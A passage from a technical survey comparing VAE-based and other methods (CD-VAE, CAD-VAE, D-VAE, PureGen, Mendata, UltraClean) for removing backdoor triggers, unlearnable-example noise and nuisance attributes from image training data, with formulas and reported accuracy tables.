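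The defender can reverse the procedure by finding the coordinates that predict the nuisance attribute and deleting those. *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) argues that real codes are rarely fully disentangled, so deletion also removes information that the task needs, as in the mixed bird code. Deletion can also miss proxies, which are other properties that reveal the attribute. For example, hair length and beards are proxies for gender, and they may sit in coordinates that the defender keeps.

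Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead make a small change to every coordinate. They train one classifier, $d$, to predict the attribute from the code and another, $g$, for the task, and use the gradients of their losses:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta_1 \nabla_z d - \eta_2 \nabla_z g\big)$$

The first gradient moves the code to make the attribute harder to predict, and the second, which is subtracted, moves it to make the task easier. Clipping limits the size of the change. The task classifier trains on the altered codes but receives unaltered ones at query time. On celebrity faces and credit records, Zhang, Huang and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and fairness than three earlier methods, with both a disentangled VAE and an ordinary one. But their classifier takes codes as input, so the method doesn't produce cleaned images.

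### Splitting the image in two

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, work with pixels instead of coordinates. Their model, CD-VAE, splits an image $x$ into a reconstruction $G(x)$ from a VAE and the residual $x - G(x)$. It trains the VAE together with a classifier $D$ that receives only the residual:

$$-\ln p(x \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \gamma \ln D_y\big(x-G(x)\big)$$

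Here $D_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The first two terms encourage the VAE to reproduce as much of the image as its rate allows, and the third encourages it to leave out the information the classifier needs. Illumination, background colours and patterns common to many classes should appear in the reconstruction, while the residual keeps sparse details such as a dog's ears and nose.

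The reconstruction and the residuals therefore swap the roles they have in ordinary VAE cleaning. The reconstruction holds what is not needed to identify the class, so a defender removing nuisance attributes would discard it and train on the residuals.

Yang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the original images, the residuals and the reconstructions, and tested each one on all three. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with $\gamma = 2$. Their ImageNet subset has 203 classes.

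| Dataset | Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on residuals | Tested on reconstructions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Originals | 96.01 | 92.68 | 18.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residuals | 95.81 | 96.20 | 18.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reconstructions | 51.84 | 25.67 | 75.25 |
| ImageNet subset | Originals | 82.53 | 11.17 | 65.26 |
| ImageNet subset | Residuals | 63.33 | 82.14 | 5.36 |
| ImageNet subset | Reconstructions | 44.46 | 1.71 | 74.08 |

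On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on residuals did almost as well on ordinary test images as one trained on the originals. This is good evidence that images missing much of their content can still be used to train another model. On the larger ImageNet images, accuracy for a classifier trained on residuals fell from 82.14% when tested on residuals to 63.33% when tested on ordinary images, so a defender would probably have to compute residuals for the queries as well.

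The split is far from complete, though. A classifier trained and tested on CIFAR-10 reconstructions still reached 75.25% accuracy, so the reconstructions kept much of the class information they were supposed to lack. Yang and colleagues did not run the opposite test of training a new network to recover the background or lighting from the residuals, which matters more for cleaning. A VAE blurs fine texture, so the residual may well contain the ripples of the sea even when the reconstruction contains its colour.

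A subtler risk is that the VAE, which learns to make its residuals easy to classify, could do so by recognising the object and adding a faint mark for its class. A classifier would then learn the mark. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence against this, because a classifier that relied on these marks would do badly on ordinary images. The large drop on ImageNet could come from such marks or from residuals looking different from photographs.

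### When the attribute and the label go together

CD-VAE's loss also doesn't encourage it to remove an attribute that predicts the class. If most gulls in the training images are by the sea, leaving the sea in the residual helps the classifier, which lowers the loss. Methods that penalise the attribute may instead remove some of the information that identifies the class.

In the dataset of gulls and pigeons, removing the sea could greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a cleaner makes its output completely independent of whether the original picture showed the sea. A classifier that uses only this output must apply the label "gull" equally often to pictures that originally had sea and those that did not. However, 95% of the pictures with sea are gulls, compared with 5% of the others. If the classifier labels half of each group "gull", it can be right about at most 55% of each, and no other proportion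 does better. A classifier that could use the whole picture might classify every bird correctly.

A weaker correlation can matter too. In one test by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the task was to say whether a celebrity has an oval face, and the attribute was gender. One gender is labeled "oval" 9.4 percentage points more often than the other, so a perfect classifier's predictions would show the same gap, and closing it would require misclassifying some faces.

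A more sensible aim is to make the output independent of the attribute within each class. The cleaned pictures of gulls then contain no information about which gulls were by the sea, and the same is true of the pigeons, but the cleaner can keep everything that distinguishes the two birds. The defender needs correct class labels for this, and enough pictures of pigeons by the sea for the decoder to learn what they look like.

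Even this may not separate the attribute from the class neatly, because some features belong to both. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2025) reserves part of the latent code for such features. Its encoder produces four codes: $z_y$ for the class, $z_a$ for the attribute, $z_r$ for what the two share, and $z_x$ for everything else. For example, a moustache is evidence of gender (the attribute), but it may also affect whether people label the face attractive (the class), so it belongs in $z_r$.

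To arrange this, the loss adds several terms to that of an ordinary VAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \mathcal{L}_y + \mathcal{L}_a - \lambda_1\big[H(\hat{y} \mid z_a) + H(\hat{a} \mid z_y)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} - \lambda_2\big[I(\hat{y};y \mid z_r) + I(\hat{a};a \mid z_r)\big]$$

The terms $\mathcal{L}_y$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ are the errors of two classifiers, one that predicts the class from $z_y$ and $z_r$ and one that predicts the attribute from $z_a$ and $z_r$. The entropies $H$ measure the uncertainty of two opposing classifiers, which predict the class from $z_a$ and the attribute from $z_y$. Training alternates between improving these opposing classifiers and changing the encoder to make their predictions less certain. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}$ penalises statistical dependence between the codes. The last term stops $z_r$ from encoding all the information by rewarding a shared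 code that leaves the class and attribute uncertain until $z_y$ or $z_a$ determines them.

One step in the derivation is weak. Ma and colleagues want the class to be unpredictable from $z_a$ when $z_r is already known, but the opposing classifier receives only $z_a$. Their loss therefore minimises a lower bound on the quantity they want to reduce, and lowering that bound does not guarantee that the quantity falls. The method also relies on opponents trained alongside the encoder, a kind that Moyer and colleagues found too easy to defeat.

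Ma and colleagues tested the codes on four image datasets. The parity gap in the next table is the difference between groups in how often the classifier gives a particular answer. The equalised-odds gap compares the groups only among images with the same true label, so it is closer to measuring independence within each class. Both gaps are zero for a classifier that treats the groups alike.

| Task | Attribute | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap | Parity gap |
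|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smiling or not (CelebA) | Gender | 92.3% | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| Over 35 or not (UTKFace) | Gender | 81.7% | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| Dog or cat | Fur colour | 77.3% | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Handwritten digit | Colour | 97.7% | 0.076 | 0.118 |

CAD-VAE had the smallest equalised-odds gap of the seven methods compared on all four tasks, and the highest accuracy on three. On each task, other methods had smaller parity gaps, but sometimes much lower accuracy. On dogs and cats, the method with the smallest parity gap (0.038) was only 68.9% accurate. This pattern would be expected if CAD-VAE keeps features that the class and the attribute share. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues report these gaps instead of how often a newly trained network can recover the attribute, so the results are not directly comparable with those for lighting or census records.

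CAD-VAE can also produce images. Replacing $z_a$ and $z_r$ with those of another person changes a face's apparent gender along with related features, such as make-up or a moustache, while replacing $z_a$ alone leaves those features unchanged. A defender could therefore choose whether to replace the shared code, $z_r$. Keeping it protects accuracy but leaves some of the attribute in the image, while replacing it removes more of the attribute but lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that replacing the codes only slightly worsened standard measures of image quality. Their main experiments do not train a new classifier on the edited faces, so they do not show how useful these images would be for training.

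### Removing triggers with the same model

Ideally, a defender would use one VAE to remove both triggers and nuisance attributes. Two of the models above come close, but neither was built for backdoors. Zong and colleagues report that Filter-VAE makes traffic-sign recognition more robust to 17 kinds of adversarial attack and image corruption. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations end up mostly in CD-VAE's residual, so at query time they classify the reconstruction instead. Doing this with a much smaller $\gamma$ of 0.002 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under one standard attack from zero to 77.05%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.01% to 86.81%. In both cases, the attacker altered queries to a classifier trained on clean data.

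CD-VAE also requires keeping the residual to remove the background, but keeping the reconstruction to remove the perturbation. A dirty-label trigger would probably end up in the residual, like the perturbation, because it predicts the given label and so helps the classifier that takes the residual as input. Training a new classifier on the reconstructions might then avoid the backdoor, but the reconstructions would still contain the nuisance attributes.

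This difficulty is general because removing an attribute and removing a trigger require different information. To remove the lighting, the VAE needs labels for the lighting or for the task. A defender has no labels for an unknown trigger, and on a dirty-label dataset the task labels reward a model for preserving the trigger. The defender could first remove triggers with a VAE that uses no labels, then correct the class labels, and finally train a second model to remove the attribute.

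Relevance scoring might remove the trigger and nuisance attributes together, if the defender has enough trusted images to train the scoring classifier. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the classifier doesn't learn to rely on it. Adding a lot of noise to a coordinate that carries the trigger should therefore have little effect on the classifier's predictions, as with the background's coordinate. The defender would then replace both coordinates with values from a trusted image. This works only if the VAE gives the trigger its own coordinate. If the VAE mixes the trigger with features of the object, as in the example of the bird and the sea, part of the trigger stays in the image.

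## What useful information is lost?

A VAE with a limited rate blurs every image it rebuilds, including images that never contained a trigger. If the blur hides the details that distinguish one class from another, a classifier trained on the cleaned images becomes less accurate.

### Why the reconstructions blur

Suppose a photograph shows striped fur, and the latent code records the fur but not the exact position of the stripes. A given pixel is then equally likely to be 100 or 140 on the scale from 0 to 255. If the decoder outputs 100, its squared error is zero half the time and 1,600 the other half, or 800 on average. If it outputs 120, the squared error is always 400. Training on squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards 120 at every such pixel, and the stripes become plain grey fur.

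*AVAE* (2020) also attributes blur to the rate term, which leaves image details uncertain, and to squared error, which turns that uncertainty into blur. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) likewise considers averaging the likely cause, and notes that pixels vary much less in VAE-generated images than in the training images. In the fur example, the stripes have a variance of 400 and the reconstruction has none, so the lost variance equals the squared error. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) found that the two were usually close in reconstructions from many networks and datasets.

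Fine details tend to disappear first. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023), in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, point out that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency, so errors in broad shapes dominate the squared error. Suppose the linear VAE's threshold $\tau$ equals the variance of patterns that repeat ten times across the image. The VAE then removes patterns that repeat ten times or more. Patterns that repeat five times have four times the threshold variance, and the VAE rebuilds 75% of their amplitude, compared with 96% for patterns that repeat twice.

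Rare details are also at risk, as with the markings on a few unusual birds in the linear model.

### PSNR in grey levels

PSNR is easier to interpret as a typical error per channel value. The table uses the earlier formula, with examples from CIFAR-10.

| PSNR (decibels) | Typical error (levels out of 255) | Example |
|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | 25.5 | Lower end of D-VAE's first round |
| 22 | 20.3 | Upper end of D-VAE's first round, or JPEG at quality 10 |
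| 25 | 14.3 | JPEG at quality 30 |
| 28 | 10.2 | D-VAE's second round, or JPEG at quality 70 |
| 30 | 8.1 | Noise that shifts every value by 8 levels |

Noise that shifts every pixel value by 8 levels has a mean squared size of 64, while a PSNR of 28 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of about 103. A reconstruction with that PSNR could therefore lack all of the noise, with lost detail making up more than a third of the error. The same PSNR could also result if the reconstruction kept all of the noise and lost a good deal of fur and feathers instead.

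PSNR also hides the loss of small objects, because it averages the error over the whole picture. Suppose a VAE rebuilds a CIFAR-10 image of a bird perfectly but erases the beak, which covers 4 by 4 pixels and differs from the background by 60 levels. The PSNR is still 30.6 decibels. Erasing a 20 by 20 pixel object with the same contrast from a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 33.6 decibels.

*BridgePure* compared CIFAR-10 images with the originals before and after cleaning, and found that D-VAE and the other existing cleaners made the perturbed images less similar to the originals. Its own cleaner made them more similar, but it learned from pairs of the same image with and without the perturbation. Cleaning therefore need not lose this much detail when the defender has examples of exactly what to remove.

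### Tightening the rate

Yu and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 before they added D-VAE's second decoder. They trained plain VAEs with different rate targets on three kinds of unlearnable example: error-minimising noise, its robust version and coloured blocks. For each target they rebuilt the training images, trained a ResNet-18 on them and tested it on normal images. PSNR fell as they tightened the rate. Accuracy first rose, because less of the perturbation survived, and then fell, because the VAE was also removing features useful for classification.

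A similar test with D-VAE's reconstructions, covering all the attacks as well as unaltered images, helps separate these two effects. At rate targets below 1.0, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the training images had contained perturbations, so nearly all the remaining loss of accuracy at those rates must come from the reconstruction.

The full two-round procedure works almost as well with targets near the best setting. Yu and colleagues tried four other pairs of targets, from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first round and from 2.5 to 3.5 in the second. Mean accuracy over eight attacks stayed between 89.1% and 89.6%, compared with 90.0% for the pair they chose. But they could compare these settings because they had clean test images and knew the attacks. A defender who has only suspect images cannot find the best setting this way. Accuracy on held-out suspect images would be misleading because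 the perturbation predicts the label there too.

At a similar PSNR, the plain VAEs gave higher accuracy than JPEG compression. They also did better than ordinary autoencoders on two of the three kinds of noise, and about equally well on the third, error-minimising noise. The next table compares JPEG with the full D-VAE procedure on all eight attacks.

| Cleaner | PSNR (decibels) | Mean accuracy (%) |
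|---|---:|---:|
| JPEG, quality 10 | 22 | 82.6 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 25 | 74.7 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 27 | 67.3 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 28 | 56.4 |
| D-VAE | 28 | 90.0 |

JPEG has to damage the image severely before it removes enough of the noise. D-VAE subtracts an estimate of the perturbation, so the gap of almost 34 points at 28 decibels overstates what a plain VAE would achieve. The gap also closes at low quality, where the reconstructions from D-VAE's tight first round, at 20 to 22 decibels, gave 81% to 84%, much like JPEG at quality 10. The choice of method seems to matter less once an image has lost that much detail.

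### The cost on unpoisoned images

Running D-VAE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.57% to 93.29%, so its mistakes on the 10,000 test images rose from 543 to 671. Cleaning a dataset as a precaution can therefore reduce accuracy even when nobody has poisoned it.

Accuracy fell more on the other two datasets, by 6.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.7 points on the ImageNet subset. These larger drops are weak evidence that cleaning does far more harm when there are many similar classes, because the two tasks were also harder to begin with. Cleaning increased the number of errors by 24% on CIFAR-10, 31% on CIFAR-100 and 19% on the ImageNet subset, so the datasets differ much less in relative terms.

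*BridgePure* independently reran D-VAE on poisoned data and found larger accuracy losses than Yu and colleagues had. Over the seven CIFAR-10 attacks that both tested, accuracy after cleaning averaged 87.5% in the rerun, 6.5 points below the same classifier's accuracy on unprotected data. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the gap was 4.7 points. Over the six attacks that both tested on CIFAR-100, the gap was 13.7 points in the rerun and 11.0 in the original. *BridgePure* did not report D-VAE's effect on unpoisoned images, so the extra loss could come from blur or from perturbations that D-VAE failed to remove.

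### Fine detail, rare classes and minority groups

The best way to test for lost detail would be a task that depends on it, such as telling car models or dog breeds apart, but nobody appears to have published such a test of VAE cleaning. *BridgePure* used datasets of cars and pets but did not run D-VAE on them. It ran a diffusion-based cleaner on the cars, and in the example shown, the cleaner blurred the lights, tyres and wheel hubs. A VAE with a tight rate would probably lose the same kinds of detail.

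A VAE can blur or distort small details in an image. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) passed 1,000 chest X-rays through the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. In a visual check of 100 reconstructions, the average score was 4.51 out of 5, and none had changed in a way that could affect a diagnosis. Most deductions were for blurred wires, devices and ribs. However, a classifier's AUC for lung lesions, the probability that it ranks a random image with a lesion above a random one without, fell from 0.766 to 0.728. The VAE also scrambled the small text in the corner of almost every image. A trigger of that size might also be distorted but still visible, which could be enough for a new classifier to learn it.

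Cleaning may also lose more information about some groups of people than others. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) studied neural image compression, which, like a VAE, trades rate against distortion, on photographs of faces. As the bit rate fell, classifiers became much less accurate at recognising facial traits in the African group, while their accuracy for other groups stayed fairly stable. Accuracy fell most for skin, eye and hair type. Conventional measures such as PSNR did not capture this bias well, so a defender who checks only the average PSNR of cleaned faces could miss a similar bias.

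There is weaker evidence in the other direction. *IB-DRR* (2021) trained a vector-quantised autoencoder on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and used it to rebuild ImageNet photographs. The paper reports that the results look adequate to the eye, and suggests that the autoencoder mainly learns to reproduce pixels, for which 50 varied classes are enough. A rare class may therefore survive if its shapes and textures also occur in common ones. But a visual check could miss the loss of a small feature that identifies the class.

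Yu et al. and Branch et al. trained classifiers on cleaned images, but they report only overall accuracy, not accuracy by class or group. On a balanced test set with 100 classes, one class could lose 30 points of accuracy and lower the average by only 0.3 points, so anyone cleaning a dataset with uneven class sizes should measure accuracy on the rare classes separately.

### Training on blurred images and testing on sharp ones

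Some of the lost accuracy comes from a mismatch between training and use. A classifier trained on reconstructions, which have little fine texture, may respond badly to the texture in ordinary query images, even if the reconstructions contained everything needed to tell the classes apart.

In *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019) trained an ImageNet classifier only on 256 by 256 pixel pictures generated by a vector-quantised autoencoder and a model of its codes. The classifier reached 54.83% accuracy on ordinary test images, and 58.74% without retraining when they first passed the test images through the autoencoder. The mismatch between autoencoder outputs and ordinary images therefore lowered accuracy by at least 3.9 points. A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.09%, but most of that gap is weak evidence about cleaning,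 because the training pictures were newly generated rather than reconstructed from real ones.

The mismatch also lowers accuracy when classifiers trained on original photographs are tested on reconstructions. In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) tested five such ImageNet classifiers on reconstructions from an ordinary autoencoder. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, including a drop from 74.02% to 71.19% for ResNet-50.

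Palacio and colleagues then retrained only the decoder, using each classifier's errors as the training signal. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 74.94%, slightly higher than on the original photographs. Because the encoder had not changed, the information must already have been reaching the decoder, which had not reproduced it in a form the classifier could use. The improvement did not always carry over to other classifiers. ResNet-50 scored only 9.25% on reconstructions tuned for AlexNet, an older network. A defender with a poisoned dataset also has no trustworthy classifier with which to retrain the decoder.

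The classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructions also did much worse on original images, but their VAE had learned to leave out class information, so ordinary cleaning should cause a smaller drop. Yu and colleagues tested on ordinary images, so their 1.3-point drop on CIFAR-10 already includes any effect of the mismatch between training and test images. They did not test on reconstructed images, which would have shown how much of the drop came from that mismatch.

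A defender can reduce the mismatch by also cleaning queries, but the queries then lose detail. A defender who has some trusted images can instead finish training on those images without cleaning them, so that the classifier also learns from sharp texture.

### Sharper decoders

A larger code can preserve more real detail. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes VAEs that reduce a 256 by 256 photograph to a 16 by 16 grid with 64 or 128 numbers at each position. On ImageNet, the PSNR is 32.72 decibels with 64 numbers, or a typical error of 5.9 levels, and 35.90 decibels with 128, or 4.1 levels. VAEs can therefore avoid badly blurring images, but one this accurate may be a poor cleaner. If it rebuilt poisoned images equally well, its error of 4 levels would be too small for it to have removed noise of 8 levels.

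A vector-quantised autoencoder can keep more detail if its grid is larger. Razavi and colleagues used two grids, a 32 by 32 grid for overall shape and a 64 by 64 grid for local texture. With 512 possible entries at each position, the two grids hold at most 46,080 bits, about 1/34 the size of the uncompressed image. That is enough for fairly sharp pictures, although their slight blur still measurably affected a standard image classifier. Even with quantisation, if the code does not specify a detail and the loss is squared error, the best output is the average of the possible versions.

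Changing the loss can make images sharper without enlarging the code. Bredell and colleagues train a second network to estimate how the VAE has blurred each image, then give more weight to errors at the frequencies that the blur suppresses. They report that this produces sharper faces and brain scans than several other losses do. But errors in reproducing fine triggers would also get more weight, which is a drawback for cleaning. In the checkerboard example, reproducing the trigger would reduce the loss more, so the VAE might do so at a lower poisoning rate.

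An adversarial loss, such as PureVQ-GAN's, penalises reconstructions that a discriminator can tell from real images. In the fur example, flat grey fur is easy to recognise as a reconstruction, so the decoder learns to draw stripes. But the code still does not determine where the stripes belong. If the decoder picks one of the two positions at random, the fur looks real, but the average squared error rises from 400 to 800. In general, a picture drawn at random from all those that fit the code has, on average, twice the squared error of their mean, so achieving perfect realism this way lowers the PSNR by about 3 decibels.

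Invented texture can still help a classifier, which may partly explain why accuracy fell when Branch and colleagues removed the discriminator. A classifier may learn what fur looks like from realistic stripes, even if they are in the wrong place, and the stripes also make the training images more like ordinary queries.

The danger is greater when the decoder invents the detail that identifies the class. Suppose two species of gull differ only in the shape of the beak, one species is rare, and the code does not record the beak. Given an image of the rare species, a decoder trained on squared error draws a blurred beak, which gives the classifier little information. A decoder trained with an adversarial loss is likely to draw a sharp beak of the common species, so the cleaned image no longer matches its label.

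## How does it compare with other ways of cleaning training data?

Instead of using a VAE, a defender can compress the images, refine them with another kind of generative model, adjust them to resemble trusted images, or delete the suspicious ones. These methods need different amounts of clean data and computing time, and they fail on different triggers. Accuracy figures are comparable only when the attack, the dataset and the poisoning rate match.

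### Compression without any training

Yu and colleagues compared D-VAE with three simple ways of cleaning images before training: saving them as JPEGs at quality 10, converting them to greyscale, and cutting the colour depth from 8 bits per channel to 2. Over the eight kinds of unlearnable example on CIFAR-10, mean accuracy was 90.01% with D-VAE, 82.64% with JPEG, 52.80% with reduced colour depth and 38.29% with greyscale.

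JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. It rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step, which is generally larger for finer patterns. At quality 10, the usual steps for brightness are 80 for the flat pattern and 255 for the finest. Noise of at most 8 levels per pixel changes any pattern's strength by at most 64. The finest patterns are rarely stronger than half their step, so they usually round to zero, which removes the noise in them along with the texture. At quality 70, the step for the finest pattern is only about 59, so some of the noise can remain.

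JPEG works less well on broad patches of colour. The coloured blocks in this test are 8 pixels wide, so they mostly change the flat pattern. After rounding, a small shift in that pattern moves some images to the next multiple of the step and leaves others unchanged, so the class average still changes. At quality 30, accuracy was 89.17% for autoregressive noise but only 42.11% for coloured blocks. At quality 10, the figures were 84.97% and 79.91%. The best setting therefore depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

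Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, in which blue usually counts for about 11%. A change of 8 levels in blue alone shifts the average by less than one level, but the same change in all three channels shifts it by the full 8 levels. Reducing an image to 2 bits per channel leaves only four possible values for each channel. Faint noise then changes the result only if it pushes a value across a boundary between two of the four, but a pixel that the attacker has set to an extreme value stays extreme.

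The results on CIFAR-100 show these differences. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training on the cleaned images.

| Perturbation | No cleaning | JPEG | Greyscale | 2 bits | D-VAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 77.61 | 57.85 | 71.59 | 63.52 | 70.72 |
| Error-minimising noise | 12.30 | 58.08 | 48.83 | 61.91 | 68.79 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 13.44 | 57.33 | 9.69 | 55.09 | 65.54 |
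| Robust error-minimising noise | 16.80 | 58.13 | 55.99 | 57.51 | 68.52 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 4.66 | 57.76 | 4.47 | 31.95 | 64.02 |
| Coloured blocks | 2.91 | 53.06 | 44.18 | 22.13 | 67.73 |
| Autoregressive noise | 2.71 | 56.60 | 23.09 | 29.68 | 63.73 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 12.56 | 54.45 | 19.33 | 11.56 | 65.10 |

After JPEG compression, accuracy is almost the same with and without poison, so JPEG has removed nearly all the harm. Scores are low because compression damages the pictures, which lowers accuracy by about 20 points even on unaltered data. Greyscale lowers accuracy by only 6 points on unaltered data but leaves several attacks almost intact. Even a defender who knew which of the three cleaners was best for each attack would average only 57.03%, compared with 66.20% for D-VAE.

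D-VAE takes longer, but the extra time is modest. On one graphics card, training it twice on CIFAR-10 took 23 minutes, the three passes over the data took less than 2, and training the classifier then took 16. Adversarial training, which leaves the dataset unchanged and trains the classifier on images perturbed to raise its error, took 229 minutes and averaged 74.68%. The defender would also have to repeat it for every new classifier, whereas a cleaned dataset can be reused.

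Simple filters do much worse against attacks that pair a high-contrast patch with wrong labels. In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) ran two standard denoising filters over a CIFAR-10 training set poisoned with Gu and colleagues' patch attack, and trained a new classifier on each result. The attack succeeded 100% of the time without cleaning, 89.75% after a median filter (which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours) and 90.00% after a non-local means filter (which averages regions that look alike). A VAE that only weakens a patch could fail in the same way.

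### Refining an image in steps

Compression applies the same fixed rule to every image. A generative model can instead learn what natural images look like and make each suspect image look more like them. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this in two ways before training.

One uses an energy-based model, a network $G$ that gives each image a single number, its energy. The model treats images with low energy as more probable. To clean an image, the program repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that lowers the energy fastest and adds a little random noise $\epsilon$:

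$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla G(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Poisoned images tend to start with higher energy than clean ones, so these steps move them towards more natural versions. The process starts from the suspect image and usually stops after 150 steps. Unlike a VAE, it doesn't compress the image into a short code, so it doesn't have to discard fine texture.

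The other way uses a diffusion model to add noise to the image and remove it again, usually in 75 steps. A standard diffusion model trains on 1,000 noise steps, but Bhat and colleagues trained theirs only on the first 250, which makes it slightly better at cleaning images but poor at generating new ones.

Both versions have to stop at the right moment. With a stronger Narcissus trigger, limited to 16 levels, 75 diffusion steps left attack success at 7.14% and clean accuracy at 91.04%. After 150 steps, both were lower, at 4.15% and 89.60%.

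Branch and colleagues compared PureVQ-GAN, their vector-quantised cleaner, with PureGen and several other defences. The next table gives attack success and clean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1%. Friendly Noise adds noise to every training image to mask the poison, and EPIC drops images whose effects on the network's weights during training seem unlike those of most other images.

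| Defence | Narcissus: success | Narcissus: accuracy | Gradient Matching: success | Gradient Matching: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.95 | 94.89 | 44.00 | 94.84 |
| EPIC | 27.31 | 82.20 | 10.00 | 85.14 |
| Friendly Noise | 8.32 | 91.01 | 0.00 | 91.15 |
| JPEG | 1.78 | 92.94 | 0.00 | 90.00 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.64 | 90.99 | 0.00 | 90.93 |
| PureGen, energy | 1.39 | 92.92 | 1.00 | 92.98 |
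| PureVQ-GAN | 1.64 | 94.61 | 0.00 | 92.80 |

JPEG and the three generative cleaners differ too little in attack success to rank them. The energy model's 1.00% is one success in 100 trials, and the Narcissus figures vary by around a point between runs. The differences in accuracy are larger, but the methods that need more compute don't always give higher accuracy. Against Narcissus, JPEG matches PureGen's energy model and beats its diffusion model by two points. Against Gradient Matching, the energy model is three points better than JPEG. Against Bullseye Polytope, the energy model is about three points worse than JPEG, and the diffusion model is one point better. All five people who built PureGen also worked on PureVQ-GAN, so this is not an independent test of either.

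PureGen's running time depends on which model the defender uses. In timings by Bhat and colleagues, 150 energy steps took 0.82 seconds, while 75 diffusion steps took 2.22 seconds, 2.7 times as long. An early version of the paper also offers the option of cleaning only the images with the highest energy, which takes less compute. The other images keep more detail, but as with any partial cleaning, the traces it leaves can become a clue to the target class.

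A generative cleaner's training data matters as much as its speed. PureGen can be trained on public images that differ from the suspect ones, and Bhat and colleagues report that it still works well when some of its training images are poisoned. Even with the advantage of a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, AVATAR averaged 84.67% over the eight kinds of unlearnable example, 5.3 points below D-VAE.

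Much of that gap comes from damage to the pictures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, AVATAR lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, to 89.61%, while D-VAE lowered it by 1.3 points. For four of the eight attacks, AVATAR's accuracy was within half a point of its score on unaltered images, so it had removed nearly all the poison. It did worse on coloured blocks (81.15%) and the one-pixel shortcut (71.62%). When Yu and colleagues made the coloured blocks four times stronger, AVATAR reached only 41.70%, compared with 86.43% for D-VAE. The added noise averages out over a block's 64 pixels, so the block remains visible and the diffusion model tends to restore it as part of the picture.

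### Moving images towards a trusted set

Some defenders have a few images they trust, such as ones their own staff took. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) uses these as a reference set to correct the rest. It adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each untrusted image $x_i$, chosen so that the untrusted images as a group resemble the reference images $r_j$.

It measures resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth. A public feature extractor $f$, such as one trained on captioned pictures from the internet, first turns every image into a list of features. In simplified form, the method then solves

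$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{g}\;\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g\big(f(r_j)\big)\right]+\lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

where $g$ is a network whose output cannot change by more than its input does. The best such $g$ finds the largest difference in average score between the two groups, and this difference equals the Wasserstein distance. Training alternates between improving $g$ and changing the images to close the gap that $g$ has found. The last term keeps the changes small.

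Unlike a VAE trained on the suspect set, Mendata doesn't depend on the trigger being rare. A trigger on many untrusted images makes them easier to tell apart from the reference images, so it should be easier for $g$ to find. But Mendata needs a representative reference set. If that set contains no birds with an unusual marking, the marking also separates the untrusted images from the reference images, and Mendata may remove it. Mendata is also limited by its feature extractor, because a trigger that barely affects the features adds almost nothing to the distance.

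Mendata's reference set may contain some poisoned images, provided their share is much smaller than in the rest of the data. A defender without trusted images can therefore use the ones an existing detector accepts as clean, and repair the others instead of discarding them. Huang, Gong and Reiter report that Mendata removed hidden behaviour more reliably than Friendly Noise at similar accuracy. They consider only clean-label manipulation, on the grounds that a data collector often assigns the labels after gathering the images. Like a VAE, Mendata would leave the wrong labels from a dirty-label attack in place.

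### Deleting images instead of repairing them

Deleting a poisoned image removes its trigger and its wrong label together. The median and non-local means filters that failed as cleaners turn out to be useful for finding the images to delete. In UltraClean, Zhao and Lao train a classifier on the suspect data and give it each training image in three versions: the original and one from each filter. If $v$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the classifier's lists of class probabilities for these versions, the image's score is

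$$s = \|v-v_1\|_1 + \|v-v_2\|_1$$

A high score means slight smoothing changes the prediction a lot, which often happens when the prediction depends on a trigger. UltraClean deletes a chosen share of the images, starting with those that have the highest scores, and the defender trains a new classifier on the rest.

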